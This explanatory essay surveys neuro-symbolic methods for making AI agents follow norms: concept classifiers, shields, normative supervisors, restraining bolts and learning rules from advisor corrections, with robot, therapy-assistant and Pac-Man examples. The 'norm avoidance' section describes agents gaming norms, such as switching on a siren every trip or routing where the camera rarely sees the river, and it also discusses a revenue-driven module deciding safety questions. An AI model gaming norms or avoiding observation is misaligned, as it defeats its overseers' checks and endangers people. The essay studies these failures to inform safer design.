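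A few labelled examples can greatly improve how well a network recognises concepts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) trains a network to turn each picture into a point in an abstract space. A concept's prototype is the average position of its labelled examples, and a new picture gets a high probability for that concept if its point is close to the prototype. With one labelled example per concept, F1 for the concepts rose from 4% to 96% on a digit task and from 25% to 94% on a puzzle with coloured shapes.

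Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report improvements on the dashcam images in BDD-OIA, but a survey by Marconato and colleagues lists their method among those that fail to remove every shortcut there. Researchers have tried four of the survey's ten strategies on BDD-OIA, including full human labels, and none has succeeded. Prototypes work best when examples of a concept form a clear cluster, as digits do. Drowning may be harder to capture this way, because a drowning person can look much like someone treading water.

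### Facts that are themselves moral judgements

GRACE's therapy rules use "this information is private" and "this harm is foreseeable" as premises. Both are partly moral judgements, unlike "a person is in the water", which only describes a scene. In the therapy example, the private information is that the patient is going to the park. A park is a public place, and in most conversations nobody would mind this being passed on. GRACE classifies it as sensitive, but the paper doesn't specify the test. Most people would accept the rule "protect private information" but disagree about what is private, and a neural classifier decides this using weights that no ethics board can read.

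Someone also has to decide how probable a harm must be before the assistant reports it, since Jahn and colleagues write that it should do so if the harm is sufficiently foreseeable. In the earlier example, 95 alarms were true and 1,998 were false, so acting on every alarm makes sense only if failing to report a real emergency is at least 21 times as bad as a needless disclosure. That ratio is a moral weight, like those in a numerical system, but it would be implicit in the classifier's cut-off, while the readable rules show only that reporting outranks privacy. Two hospitals with identical published rules could therefore treat their patients quite differently if they used different cut-offs.

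Probabilities are also harder to interpret for such predicates. If a classifier outputs 0.6 for "drowning", someone can look at the river and check whether a person is drowning. But a classifier might output 0.6 for "private" because six out of ten people who labelled the training data called a diagnosis private. That number measures disagreement among the labellers, so examining the diagnosis further would not settle whether it is private. The formula for combining probabilities treats both kinds of 0.6 alike.

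Designers can make some of the moral judgement explicit by defining the predicate. For example, they might define information as private if it concerns the patient's health, the patient shared it in confidence, and the recipient is outside the care team. An ethics board can then dispute each condition. But deciding whether something was shared in confidence still requires judgement, and each condition needs its own detector. If a definition has five conditions and each detector is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five are right only 77% of the time. A short definition also won't cover every case that people would recognise as private, which is one reason designers use learned classifiers.

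### Labels, calibration and asking a person

The most direct remedy for wrong concepts and shortcuts is to have people label the facts. Labels are expensive, and in the worst case people would have to label every combination of facts, since a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong. Large pretrained models can supply labels cheaply, but Marconato and colleagues warn that they make mistakes even on basic concepts. For a predicate such as "private", the designers also have to choose whose labels to use. A patient and a hospital lawyer may disagree, and training on the majority view would hide the disagreement.

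Better estimates of uncertainty would at least show where the facts are unreliable. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the facts to which it gives a probability of 0.9 are true. Systems with shortcuts tend to give high probabilities to wrong facts. A method called bears trains several networks that all get the answers right but differ as much as possible in the facts they predict. If one network classifies pedestrians as red lights and another does the reverse, the average of their predictions is uncertain about both but stays confident about green lights.

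In Song and Hoehndorf's driving test, an ensemble of three such networks had a calibration error of 0.18, compared with 0.33 for a single network. The ensemble's confidence was therefore a better guide to how far to trust the facts, although its F1 for them was slightly lower, at 0.29 against 0.33. Song and Hoehndorf's own soft rules gave the best F1 of any method without fact labels but also the worst calibration error, 0.35. A designer who wants both accurate facts and reliable confidence may need to combine methods.

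A single network that treats facts as independent usually can't represent this kind of uncertainty, where one fact or the other is true but it's unclear which. The robot that saw one figure at the edge of the bridge had the same problem. Newer extractors based on diffusion models fill in the facts step by step and can represent these dependencies.

Good uncertainty estimates also reduce the number of human labels needed, because engineers can ask people about only the most doubtful facts. Marconato and colleagues report that this works better with BEARS than with an ordinary network's confidence, which is often uninformative.

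A running system can use the same estimates to decide when to hand a case to a person. A therapy assistant, for example, could send doubtful messages to a clinician. But if the network relies on an undetected shortcut, its confidence may be too high to ever trigger a review. Review also takes a lot of time when emergencies are rare. At five minutes per alarm, a clinician would need about 174 hours to review the 2,093 alarms in the earlier example and find the 95 real emergencies. The clinician would also intrude on patients' privacy by reading nearly 2,000 messages from people who were in no danger.

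Some cases are too urgent to wait for a person to decide. If the bridge robot is 60% sure that someone is drowning and idles until it gets an answer, it protects the person on the bridge but may let the swimmer drown. Its designers therefore have to decide in advance which risk to take.

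## Turning obligations into actions and blocking violations

Once the system has its facts, the stored rules turn them into duties such as "rescue the person". The robot has no such command. It can only move to a neighbouring tile, idle, or pull someone out of the water. Baum and colleagues therefore treat an action type φ as a set of trajectories: all the sequences of primitive actions that would realise φ from the current state s. From these they collect the possible first steps:

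T₁(φ, s) = {a : some trajectory that realises φ from s begins with a}

A shield is a filter that removes forbidden actions. If S* is the proper scenario the robot has chosen, the actions that remain are those that can begin every duty in it:

Shield(s) = ⋂ T₁(Conc(δ), s), over all rules δ in S*

Suppose the robot stands just north of the bridge, someone is on the first bridge tile, and a swimmer is drowning on the far side. Then:

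T₁(wait, s) = {north, east, west, idle, pull out}

T₁(rescue, s) = {south}

The sets share no action, so the robot can't accept both duties. If it ranks rescue higher, S* contains only the rescue rule and the shield leaves only {south}. If it has no ranking and draws "wait", the shield leaves the other five actions, and the delivery network picks the one it rates highest. If the swimmer is instead just west of the robot's route, near its own shore, T₁(rescue, s) is {west}. The robot can then accept both duties, and the shield leaves only {west}.

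The shield always leaves at least one action, because duties with no first step in common never belong to the same proper scenario. But the definitions give the wrong result when a duty is impossible. Suppose the swimmer is out of reach, so no trajectory realises the rescue. The program adds "not rescue" to the background facts, but the rescue rule is still triggered and outranks waiting. Together, "rescue" and "not rescue" entail everything, including "not wait". The impossible duty therefore defeats the duty to wait, and the only proper scenario is the empty one. The robot then has no duties, so the shield permits it to push the person off the bridge to deliver its package. A designer can prevent this by dropping impossible duties before comparing ranks.

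### Whether first steps add up to a rescue

Baum and colleagues take the sets T₁ as given, but supplying them is a lot of work. With a robot and two people on a seven-by-seven map, there are up to 49³ = 117,649 arrangements, and each needs a set for every action type. In practice, someone has to write a program that computes the sets, and whether the robot ever completes a rescue depends on which trajectories that program includes.

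Suppose the swimmer is three tiles to the east. A trajectory that goes one tile west before turning back to reach the swimmer also realises the rescue. If the program counts such trajectories, "west" is a permissible first step. Once the robot has stepped west and back east, "west" is permissible again, so it can go back and forth until the swimmer drowns while taking only actions the shield permits. The delivery network may even select these moves if the package has to go west. Counting only the shortest routes solves the problem, but it also forbids harmless detours, such as walking around a bystander.

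A better solution is to count only trajectories that end before the swimmer drowns. If the swimmer has five steps left and the rescue takes three, the robot can waste one step going west and one coming back, but after that only the direct route counts. In a deterministic world, every permitted step leaves at least one successful trajectory, so the rescue is certain. But it can fail if someone walks into the robot's path, if the robot doesn't know how long the swimmer has, or if it draws a new scenario at each step and switches to another duty.

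Looking only at first steps can also hide a conflict. If the robot has time to save only one of two swimmers, and the routes to them split at a fork to the east, both rescues begin with "east", so the program finds no conflict until the robot reaches the fork.

Dargasz lets the trained networks supply these sets. For a moral goal such as rescue, the rescue policy picks one action, so T₁ has exactly one member. For a moral constraint such as not pushing anyone, T₁ contains every action whose estimated risk of violating the constraint is low enough. Dargasz proves that the rescue policy's action also conforms to every other duty in S*. If it didn't, the two sets would share no action, and the duties would count as conflicting. However, the proof only covers the sets that the networks produce, so the action could still violate a duty if a network misjudges the risk of a collision.

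Having only one permissible action also creates conflicts that a larger set would avoid. Suppose the robot could reach the swimmer by a second, slightly longer route over another bridge, but the rescue policy selects the shorter route, where the robot would have to push a bystander into the river. The program then treats rescuing and not pushing as conflicting obligations and gives priority to rescue, so the robot pushes the bystander even though it could have saved the swimmer by using the other bridge.

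### Safety and liveness

Dargasz relates these two categories of duty to an older distinction in computer science. Informally, a safety property holds if something bad never happens, and a liveness property holds if something good eventually happens. The exact definitions concern infinite sequences of states, or runs:

- P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy P.
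- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies P.

"Never push anyone off the bridge" is a safety property, because once the robot pushes someone, nothing it does later can undo the violation. For a liveness property, Dargasz imagines a river in which people can't climb out but never drown. The robot ought to pull them out eventually, but it could still comply after a million idle steps. No single step makes a violation certain, so a shield that blocks only such steps would never intervene.

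A deadline turns the duty to rescue into a safety property. "Pull the swimmer out within ten steps" is permanently violated if the swimmer is still in the water after ten steps. A designer could therefore write both of the robot's duties as constraints by giving each harm a score and capping the total. Dargasz notes that caps of zero for both pushing and drowning may forbid every action in a dilemma, while a cap of zero for pushing and one for drowning prioritizes avoiding direct harm. She still prefers to treat rescue as a change of task. This makes practical sense because a constraint would leave the delivery network in control, and that network hasn't been trained to find swimmers.

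### The normative supervisor

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes how the 2021 normative supervisor filters an agent's actions. At each step, a translator turns the current state into a list of facts and the norms into rules of defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligation whose rules can have exceptions. The theorem prover SPINdle derives their consequences, and the supervisor lets the agent choose only among compliant actions.

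In traffic law, for example, "Do not proceed at a red light" is a regulative norm, which governs what the agent does. "Turning right counts as proceeding" is a constitutive norm, which links a concrete act to a legal concept. Together they forbid turning right at a red light. If the law permits a right turn when it is safe, the translator writes this as a defeater, a rule that blocks the prohibition without creating a duty to turn. Further strict rules make actions mutually exclusive, so a duty to stop forbids every other action.

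SPINdle computes a single set of conclusions in time proportional to the size of the theory. But if two conflicting rules have no ranking, defeasible deontic logic derives neither obligation. In the bridge example, the robot would have no obligation to wait or to rescue, and nothing would stop it from continuing its delivery and colliding with the bystander. Baum and colleagues instead choose between the duties at random, which at least commits the robot to one of them.

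Neufeld tested the supervisor on a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man. The player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding a ghost. After eating a special pellet, the player can eat the ghost for 200 extra points. The norms said that Pac-Man must be benevolent, that eating a person is not benevolent, and that eating the ghost counts as eating a person. The prover had to combine these to conclude that Pac-Man must not eat the ghost.

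Neufeld also used the prover's verdicts to train the agent, which received a fixed penalty p whenever the prover showed that its action was forbidden. The agent learned to estimate future penalties separately from future points. It could then either give avoiding penalties strict priority over points or add the two estimates with a suitable weight. The size of p doesn't affect which policy has the smallest expected penalty, because doubling p doubles every policy's expected penalty. This removes one arbitrary choice, although the weighted version still needs a large enough weight. Both versions learned the same policy. The table shows the averages over 1,000 test games.

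| Agent | Games won | Score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on points only | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| The same, with supervisor | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Trained with penalties | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| The same, with supervisor | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The supervisor alone stopped the violations but ruined the agent's play, because the agent had learned a strategy that relied on forbidden moves. Dargasz's delivery robot stalled in front of a newly closed bridge for the same reason. Penalties taught the agent to plan around the norm, but it still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. Combining the supervisor with penalties gave the best results. The only remaining violation was an accident in which Pac-Man hit the ghost while eating the special pellet.

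In a larger maze with two ghosts, the agent that put penalties strictly first never left its starting position, since it could not break a norm there. Agents that used the weighted sum kept playing. When Neufeld gave one of them permission to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one, it still avoided both. Its inputs counted nearby ghosts regardless of colour, so it could not learn the exception. With a separate input for each colour, it ate an average of 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game.

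### Duties that begin with a violation

A contrary-to-duty obligation, such as the duty to apologise for breaking a promise, arises only when an agent has violated another obligation. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, use the standard example of a cottage that must not have a fence. If it does have one, the fence must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, it may have a fence. The seaside rule is an exception that cancels the prohibition, so the owner of a seaside cottage does nothing wrong by having a fence. The white-fence rule leaves the prohibition in force, so the owner of an inland cottage still violates it even if the fence is white.

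In standard deontic logic, something is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world. Suppose a cottage should have no fence, but any fence it does have should be white. The cottage has no fence in any ideal world, so the logic can't rank a white fence above a red one. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) argues that a theory of such duties needs degrees of better and worse. The cottage example needs at least three: no fence, a white fence, and a fence of another colour.

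An ordinary shield classifies actions only as permitted or forbidden. If a designer builds one from the safety property "never push anyone", then once the robot has pushed someone, nothing it does next can satisfy the property. The shield therefore can't rank rescuing the victim above driving on.

Neufeld found a similar problem with the penalties. Suppose an agent ought to do *a* and, if it doesn't, ought to do *b*. It could also do *c*. Because doing *a* rules out *b* and *c*, the first duty forbids both. The agent gets the same penalty for *b* as for *c*, so it has no incentive to make amends by doing *b*. Neufeld suggests graded penalties that depend on how much of the norm system an action violates.

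When no action complies, the original supervisor already makes such a comparison. It scores each action by how much of the norm system it would violate and recommends those with the smallest violations. Hatschka and colleagues rebuilt the supervisor with answer set programming, in which a solver searches for sets of conclusions that satisfy a list of rules. They write norms as weak constraints, which the solver may violate for a penalty. The solver minimises the penalty at the most important level first, then at each lower level in turn. Dilemmas and contrary-to-duty obligations therefore need no separate fallback.

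In the larger Pac-Man maze, with both ghosts off limits, Hatschka and colleagues' version ate 0.031 ghosts per game, compared with 0.043 for the 2021 supervisor, and won slightly more often. When only the blue ghost was off limits, their version ate fewer blue ghosts than the supervisor (0.001 per game against 0.01) but also won fewer games (90.6% against 94%). They suggest that their Pac-Man would lose a game rather than eat the blue ghost.

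The bridge robot needs no special rule to rescue someone it has pushed, because "a person is drowning" is true regardless of who caused it. For the robot to apologise, a designer would have to give it a record of its violations, because the premise "the robot pushed someone" is about the past and the labelling function reads only the current state.

It is also hard to test what an agent does after a violation, because a well-trained agent rarely commits one. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) therefore forces the violation. In its example, an agent ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet isn't full, ought to place an order. The method puts the agent in a state where it has failed to keep the cabinet full and checks whether the obligation to place an order holds from there.

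### Restraining bolts

A restraining bolt in *Star Wars* is a device that makes droids obey. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) uses the name for a set of rules that an outside authority attaches to a learning agent. The rules are formulas about sequences of events, and the agent earns extra reward when it satisfies them. The authority can use its own description of the world, so its rules can mention people in danger even if the agent's inputs contain only tile positions.

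Rewarding compliance works badly for conditional norms. "If someone is drowning, rescue them" holds whenever nobody is drowning, so an agent can collect rewards by dragging out its task on a quiet day. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, therefore penalise violations instead. For a norm that requires α whenever β holds, the violation formula is

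♢(β ∧ ¬α)

where ♢ means "at some point". A duty with a deadline δ has the formula ♢(β ∧ (¬α U δ)), where U means "until": β occurs, and α fails to happen until the deadline arrives.

A program turns each formula into an automaton, a small machine that changes state as events occur. For the duty to rescue anyone the robot has pushed, the automaton moves from "nothing owed" to "rescue owed" after a push, and to "violated" if the person drowns before being rescued. The agent receives this state along with the map, which gives it the memory that the labelling function lacks. After a violation, the agent receives the penalty and the automaton resets, so a second violation also counts.

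This handles contrary-to-duty obligations well. Suppose the penalty is 10 points for pushing someone into the water and another 20 for leaving them to drown. The robot then loses nothing if it doesn't push, 10 points if it pushes and rescues the victim, and 30 if it pushes and drives on. This gives the three levels required in the cottage example.

The 2024 work set its penalties by trial and error. A year later, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan treated each norm as a separate objective and gave an algorithm that calculates penalties large enough to enforce a ranking of the norms. Once the agent has learned to predict violations of a norm, an engineer can switch that norm off by setting its weight to zero, or restore it later. They also prove that a policy that is optimal for every norm minimises the expected discounted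 number of violations of each. Such a policy exists if every state offers an action that is best for all the norms. When norms conflict, the ranking decides which comes first.

"Discounted" means that later violations count for less, which suits few moral duties. With a typical discount factor of 0.99 per step, a violation 100 steps from now counts 0.37 times as much as one now. Two violations at that point add up to 0.73, so a policy that commits both can score better than one that commits a single violation now.

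Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, extend the method to neural networks, which can handle far larger environments. The algorithm for calculating penalties doesn't scale to these environments, so they search for good penalties by sampling. They also drop the strict ranking of norms, which can paralyse an agent that always runs some risk of breaking the top norm, as with the Pac-Man that never moved. Instead, a large improvement on a lower norm can justify a marginal loss on a higher one, though someone has to decide what counts as marginal.

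### Duties with a required probability

When outcomes are uncertain, a designer may want to require that a rescue succeed with at least a certain probability. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use constraints such as "with probability at least 0.85, reach the goal without first hitting a hazard". Such constraints cover duties to achieve something, which a filter on single actions handles poorly.

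Their algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the constraint. It then visits each state, keeps only the actions whose chance of success from that state is high enough, and switches to the most rewarding of these if that improves the total reward. It stops when no single switch helps, so it can miss a better policy that requires several changes at once. This happened on a six-state model under the constraint quoted above. When the algorithm sometimes tried actions at random, it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

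Makarova and Abbas state a theorem that the version without random choices always ends with a policy that satisfies the constraint, but the check at each state doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the required probability of success is 40%. From the start, the agent has a 50% chance of reaching a junction and otherwise fails. At the junction, the careful route always succeeds, so the overall chance of success is 50%. A more rewarding route succeeds 40% of the time, which passes the check at the junction, so the algorithm switches to it. The chance of success from the start then falls to 20%. To prevent this, the algorithm would have to recalculate the probability from the start before accepting each change.

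### The Pinocchio pipeline and norm avoidance

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) combines Neufeld's norm-guided training with the argumentation-based judges of AJAR. The doctoral thesis casts the learning agent as Pinocchio, who does whatever earns a reward, and the symbolic component as Jiminy Cricket, his conscience. Advisors represent stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and the police. They exchange arguments about whether a norm applies in the current context, and the agent learns from the result. Because writing these arguments by hand is laborious, Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts them automatically.

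The thesis describes a problem it calls norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to game the norms instead of following them. Suppose an ambulance may exceed the speed limit only while its siren is on. An agent rewarded for arriving early can learn to switch on the siren for every trip. It never violates the norm as written, so a shield won't block it and a restraining bolt won't penalise it. Similarly, if rescues delay a reason-based robot's deliveries, its delivery network might learn to take routes from which the camera rarely sees the river.

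### Guarantees and their assumptions

The methods differ most in what they need to know about the environment.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| First-step shield | Each action can begin every accepted duty | Someone has supplied correct first steps for every state |
| Learned rescue policy and risk filter | Each action fits the networks' own estimates | The networks' estimates hold in the new environment |
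| Normative supervisor | The agent takes a forbidden action only if no action complies | Correct labels and norms that cover the effects of each action |
| Ordered restraining bolts | The optimal policy minimises expected discounted violations, in order of priority | Correct labels and enough training to find that policy |
| Constrained policy improvement | A required probability of success, if the algorithm also checks it from the start | Known probabilities for the effects of every action |

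The supervisor needs no model of how the world will develop, so it is easy to attach to an existing agent, but it can't predict later violations. In the larger maze, Pac-Man sometimes got trapped between two edible ghosts and had to eat one, although every earlier move had been compliant. Shields in safe reinforcement learning can block the move that leads into such a trap if engineers give them an abstract model of the environment. That protection no longer holds if the model leaves out a way for the ghosts to move. Restraining bolts need no such model because the agent learns from experience which situations lead to violations. However, it has to commit violations during training, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real bridge.

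## Learning reasons from case-by-case correction

The robot that Baum and colleagues designed learns from its violations, as an agent with a restraining bolt does. But a single objection can be enough to teach it, because the advisor tells it which duty it missed and why. The robot stores this as a default rule that a person can read.

### The update, line by line

The robot starts with no rules and no priorities. At each step it derives its duties, chooses a proper scenario S*, and acts. The advisor then looks at the state, the morally relevant facts in it, and the action. If the action was permissible, the advisor stays silent. Otherwise the advisor returns a pair (φ, X), which means "you ought to have done φ, because of X". Three lines of the algorithm process the pair:

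δ_new := X → φ

D := D ∪ {δ_new}

< := < ∪ {δ < δ_new : δ in S*}

The program turns the complaint into a default rule and adds it to the stored rules D, which changes nothing if the rule is already there. It then ranks the rule above every rule in the scenario that the robot had chosen when it went wrong. On the bridge, learning could go like this:

| Situation | What the robot does | Correction | What changes |
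|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is drowning | Carries on with its delivery | Rescue, because of the drowning | New rule δ2: drowning → rescue |
| Someone is on the bridge | Pushes them off | Wait, because of the person on the bridge | New rule δ1: bridge → wait |
| Both, and the person on the bridge blocks the rescue | Draws "wait" at random | Rescue, because of the drowning | New priority δ1 < δ2 |
| Both again | Rescues the swimmer | None | Nothing |

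In the third situation, the robot could also have drawn "rescue". The advisor would not have objected, so the robot would have learned nothing and would choose at random again in the next dilemma. If it draws once per dilemma, it needs two dilemmas on average to learn the priority.

Each of the first two lessons also puts somebody in danger, so at a real river the designers would have to supply the obvious rules in advance.

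### Two messages to a therapy assistant

The GRACE paper by Jahn and colleagues illustrates this with a hypothetical therapy assistant. The assistant starts with a rule to protect privacy-sensitive data and a rule to follow the patient's explicit wishes, and the second rule takes priority over the first.

A patient writes, "I'm going to the park and will hurt myself." The Moral Module classifies the patient's location as sensitive and finds no wish in the message, so the only action type it permits is protecting the location. The assistant can't usefully alert the emergency services without telling them where to go. The Decision-Making Module proposes doing nothing, and the Guard allows this because it discloses nothing.

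However, the privacy rule blocks only the report. The assistant could have kept talking to the patient or given them a crisis line number without revealing the location. The Decision-Making Module selected silence, and it had no stored rule against it.

The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported the harm because it was foreseeable. Reporting was not among the permitted action types, so the Moral Module attributes the error to its own rules. It adds the rule "if harm X is foreseeable, report X" and ranks it above every rule that the message triggered, which in this case is only the privacy rule. The message contained no wish, so reporting remains unranked relative to wishes.

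In the next message, the patient announces the same plan and asks the assistant not to intervene. Since neither reporting the plan nor respecting the patient's wishes is ranked above the other, the Moral Module permits either. As the paper continues the example, the Decision-Making Module proposes a phone call, and the Guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service.

### Letting the goal-seeking module decide

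GRACE is meant to keep an agent's goals from deciding moral questions, but here the module that pursues the goal decides whether to call for help. Jahn and colleagues allow this deliberately, so that the module can use its own estimates of the danger and of how likely an intervention is to succeed. Each option also has an undefeated reason supporting it, so under the reason theory the assistant does nothing wrong either way.

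This is a good argument for using the module's estimates of risk, but not for using its goal. Jahn and colleagues let the module consider both. In their example the goal is to provide appropriate therapy, which favours the call. But if a company trained the module to keep patients subscribed, and patients tended to cancel after an unwanted visit from the police, the module would respect the patient's wish whenever the rules left it a choice. The Guard would pass these decisions, even though they were based on the company's income and a patient's life could be at stake. To prevent this, a designer could let the module break ties using its risk estimates but not its expected reward, or send ties to a clinician when there is time.

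The advisor can also close the gap by objecting. If the assistant stays silent when the advisor wanted a report, the Moral Module should learn to rank reporting above wishes. To do so, it must first attribute the error to itself. In the first case it did this because reporting was missing from the permitted set. Now reporting is in the set, so the same test would wrongly attribute the error to the Decision-Making Module, whose action was also permitted. The paper's general description gives a better test. If the action fits any permitted type and the advisor still objects, the set was too permissive. If the Decision-Making Module happens to do what the advisor would have wanted, the advisor does not object, and the choice is left to the network again for the next patient.

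### Building norms from cases

Baum and colleagues based the update on a 2022 paper by Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty, who took their model from the common law, where a court's decision in one case constrains how later courts may decide similar cases. In a talk with the same title as the paper, *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, Canavotto (2023) describes the result as a body of norms that grows piece by piece, from many sources, in response to particular circumstances. Thölke (2024) explains in *Towards a generalized Reason Model* that Canavotto and Horty apply the idea to a childcare robot and to the choice between possible recipients of a donor organ. The system would collect cases by observing people or extract them from documents.

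In Horty's model of precedent, a case consists of a set of facts, a decision for one of two sides, and the court's reason for it. Every fact favours one side or the other. If the court decides for the plaintiff because of fact V, it ranks V above all the facts in the case that favoured the defendant, separately and in combination. Horty argues in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* that courts are best thought of as generating a shared priority ordering on reasons, not as making and amending rules. The last line of the robot's update imitates the court's ranking, with S* in place of the losing side.

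The imitation goes wrong when an agent has more than two rules. In Horty's model, everything on the losing side opposed the decision, but S* can contain rules that have nothing to do with the complaint. Suppose the first patient had added, "and please don't bring up my family." That triggers the wish rule, although the assistant can report the danger without mentioning the family. The advisor makes the same objection as before, and the update now ranks reporting above wishes as well as above privacy. (The 2024 algorithm uses the rules in the chosen scenario and GRACE uses all the triggered rules, but the two sets are the same here.) When the next patient asks the assistant not to intervene, reporting already outranks that wish, so there is no tie and the assistant has to report. The remark about family has therefore determined whether patients can refuse an intervention, which nobody had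 considered.

### Cycles

Suppose the advisor thinks the assistant should have followed the patient's wish in that case instead of reporting. The update ranks wishes above reporting, but it never deletes anything, so reporting also still outranks wishes. By Horty's definitions, each rule now defeats the other, and reporting still defeats privacy, so the only proper scenario is the empty one. When a patient sends the same message again, the assistant has no duty to report the danger, follow the wish, or protect the location. Further objections of either kind don't help, because the rankings they would add are already stored or, in the 2024 version, because S* is now empty and there is nothing to rank the rule above.

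Baum and colleagues note that human feedback may be inconsistent and leave the problem to future work. For the first implementation, they plan a programmed advisor whose answers are always consistent. Consistency is enough for the two rules on the bridge, but it did not prevent the cycle in the therapy example. The advisor there consistently wanted a report when the location's privacy was the only reason against it, and no report when the patient refused help. The cycle came from the unnecessary ranking. A designer could prevent it by ranking the new rule only above rules that conflict with it in the case at hand, which the robot's program can already check.

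That repair can't prevent a cycle when advisors really disagree. If one advisor tells the robot to rescue the swimmer and another tells it to wait for the person on the bridge, the two duties defeat each other. The robot may then push the person on the bridge into the river, ignore the swimmer, and deliver its package, even though both advisors were trying to protect someone. Letting the latest correction replace earlier ones would remove the cycle, but the robot's priorities would then depend on which advisor corrected it last.

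### How courts live with contradictory precedents

Legal theorists have a better answer, because real collections of precedents contain contradictions. Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (2022), studies a rule that Horty suggested: a court may contradict a precedent, but it may not introduce a new contradiction. If Γ is the set of past cases, c is the proposed decision, and inc(Γ) is the set of contradictory rankings in Γ, then c is permissible if

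inc(Γ ∪ {c}) ⊆ inc(Γ)

Canavotto proves that at least one decision is always permissible, so a court never faces two contradictory requirements. In the bridge case, the robot may either wait or rescue after the advisors disagree, because each decision repeats a ranking already on record, but it must do one or the other. A contradiction therefore has the same effect as a tie and doesn't cancel both duties.

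Contradictory precedents can still yield a clear answer. In one of Canavotto's examples, people who have moved abroad ask to change their tax residence. Mr A has a permanent job abroad but has spent only a month there, and the court refuses because of the short stay. Mrs B also has a permanent job and a one-month stay, plus a foreign bank account, and the court agrees because of her job. The two decisions conflict over whether a job outweighs a short stay. Mr C has the job and the short stay, but he still owns a house in his home country. The court must refuse his request because Mr A's case counts against him and Mrs B's doesn't support him. No court has found that a job outweighs a short stay and a house together.

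Checking every pair of opposing reasons for contradictions would be slow, because ten facts on each side produce about a million pairs. Canavotto shows that comparing the proposed decision with each past case is enough. With 50 cases on each side, this takes at most 150 comparisons.

The precedent model also limits how far a single correction reaches. The assistant learned from a threat of self-harm that it should report any foreseeable harm, and that this outranks protecting any private data. The same rule covers a patient who mentions starting to smoke again, since that harm is foreseeable too. Dargasz counts this breadth as a strength, since the agent can apply what it has learned wherever the same morally relevant facts hold. A court would be less bound, because the first case ranks the foreseeable harm only above the facts that favoured silence in that case. If the smoker's case includes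 a further fact in favour of silence, such as that the harm is years away, no precedent ranks the harm above that combination of facts, and the court may decide either way. Lawyers call this distinguishing a precedent. To do the same, the assistant would have to store the facts of each case along with the ranking, and it would need a detector for "the harm is years away".

The precedent model has weaknesses as a guide for machines. When both decisions are permissible but each contradicts some precedent, Canavotto proposes preferring the one with fewer precedents against it and at least as many in its favour. This works in courts, where each case takes effort, but an advisor to a machine could outvote another's careful judgement by submitting the same complaint 20 times. The model also allows only two outcomes. Thölke considers this too crude outside the law, because a system cannot choose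 the lesser of two evils if it can only classify both as bad.

### Who should be the advisor

Jahn and colleagues suggest that the advisor could be a user, a human overseer, an expert committee, a set of principles drawn up through public deliberation, or a mixture of these. Dargasz mentions a group of stakeholders. Because the GRACE paper gives the advisor the final say even if the agent disputes a rule, the choice of advisor matters a great deal.

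Users are available to correct the assistant in every conversation, but the patient who asked it not to intervene would object to the phone call. If patients' objections counted as corrections, the assistant could learn from this one never to report self-harm, and it would apply that lesson to every other patient covered by the same reason theory. A clinician who reviews transcripts would be more detached but may know things about the patient that the assistant doesn't. If the clinician's correction depends on a fact the assistant can't detect, the Moral Module can store the rule but will never apply it.

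A committee that votes case by case can produce a cycle of priorities even if each member is consistent. Suppose the first member ranks reporting above wishes and wishes above privacy. The second ranks wishes first, then privacy, then reporting, and the third ranks privacy first, then reporting, then wishes. The committee then votes two to one for reporting over wishes, for wishes over privacy, and for privacy over reporting. It can avoid the cycle by giving the chair a casting vote or by voting on complete rankings, but different procedures can produce different priorities, so choosing one is partly a moral decision. Thölke expects similar trouble for the childcare robot, since parents from different families are unlikely to agree on every situation.

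Early researchers left out cases on which people disagreed. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who built GenEth, began teaching machines ethical principles from cases in the 2000s. Their project website, Machine Ethics, says they collect cases in which people generally agree on the right action, identify the features and duties that matter in them, derive a principle that balances the duties when they conflict, and build the principle into a system. A principle derived this way is plausibly acceptable to most people. But experts disagree about cases like the patient who refuses help, so the system has to extrapolate to them.

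Advisors can be wrong even when they all agree. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) object to deriving a machine's ethics from what people do or think, because judging an action right doesn't make it right. They cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned racist language from Twitter users, and research in which professional ethicists' judgements were as vulnerable to bias as laypeople's. They want designers to start from principles justified independently in ethical theory and use machine learning only to establish the facts to which the principles apply.

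The objection is less damaging to a system whose advisor gives reasons than to one that copies behaviour. The advisor makes a moral claim, "you ought to have rescued her because she was drowning", and other people can dispute it. But the program accepts the claim because the advisor made it, and this authority needs a justification that the algorithm can't provide. Baum and colleagues call an action justified if the agent's own reasons support it, and justifiable if all the reasons that actually exist support it. A robot with a prejudiced advisor could be fully justified in the first sense and still act terribly. Kim and colleagues' alternative also requires a choice of authority, because someone has to select the principles.

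### Whether the method is neutral between moral theories

Dargasz presents learning from reasons as a way to avoid tying machines to a particular moral theory. The algorithm treats all advisors alike, storing a utilitarian's correction in the same way as a Kantian's without requiring either to explain the theory behind it.

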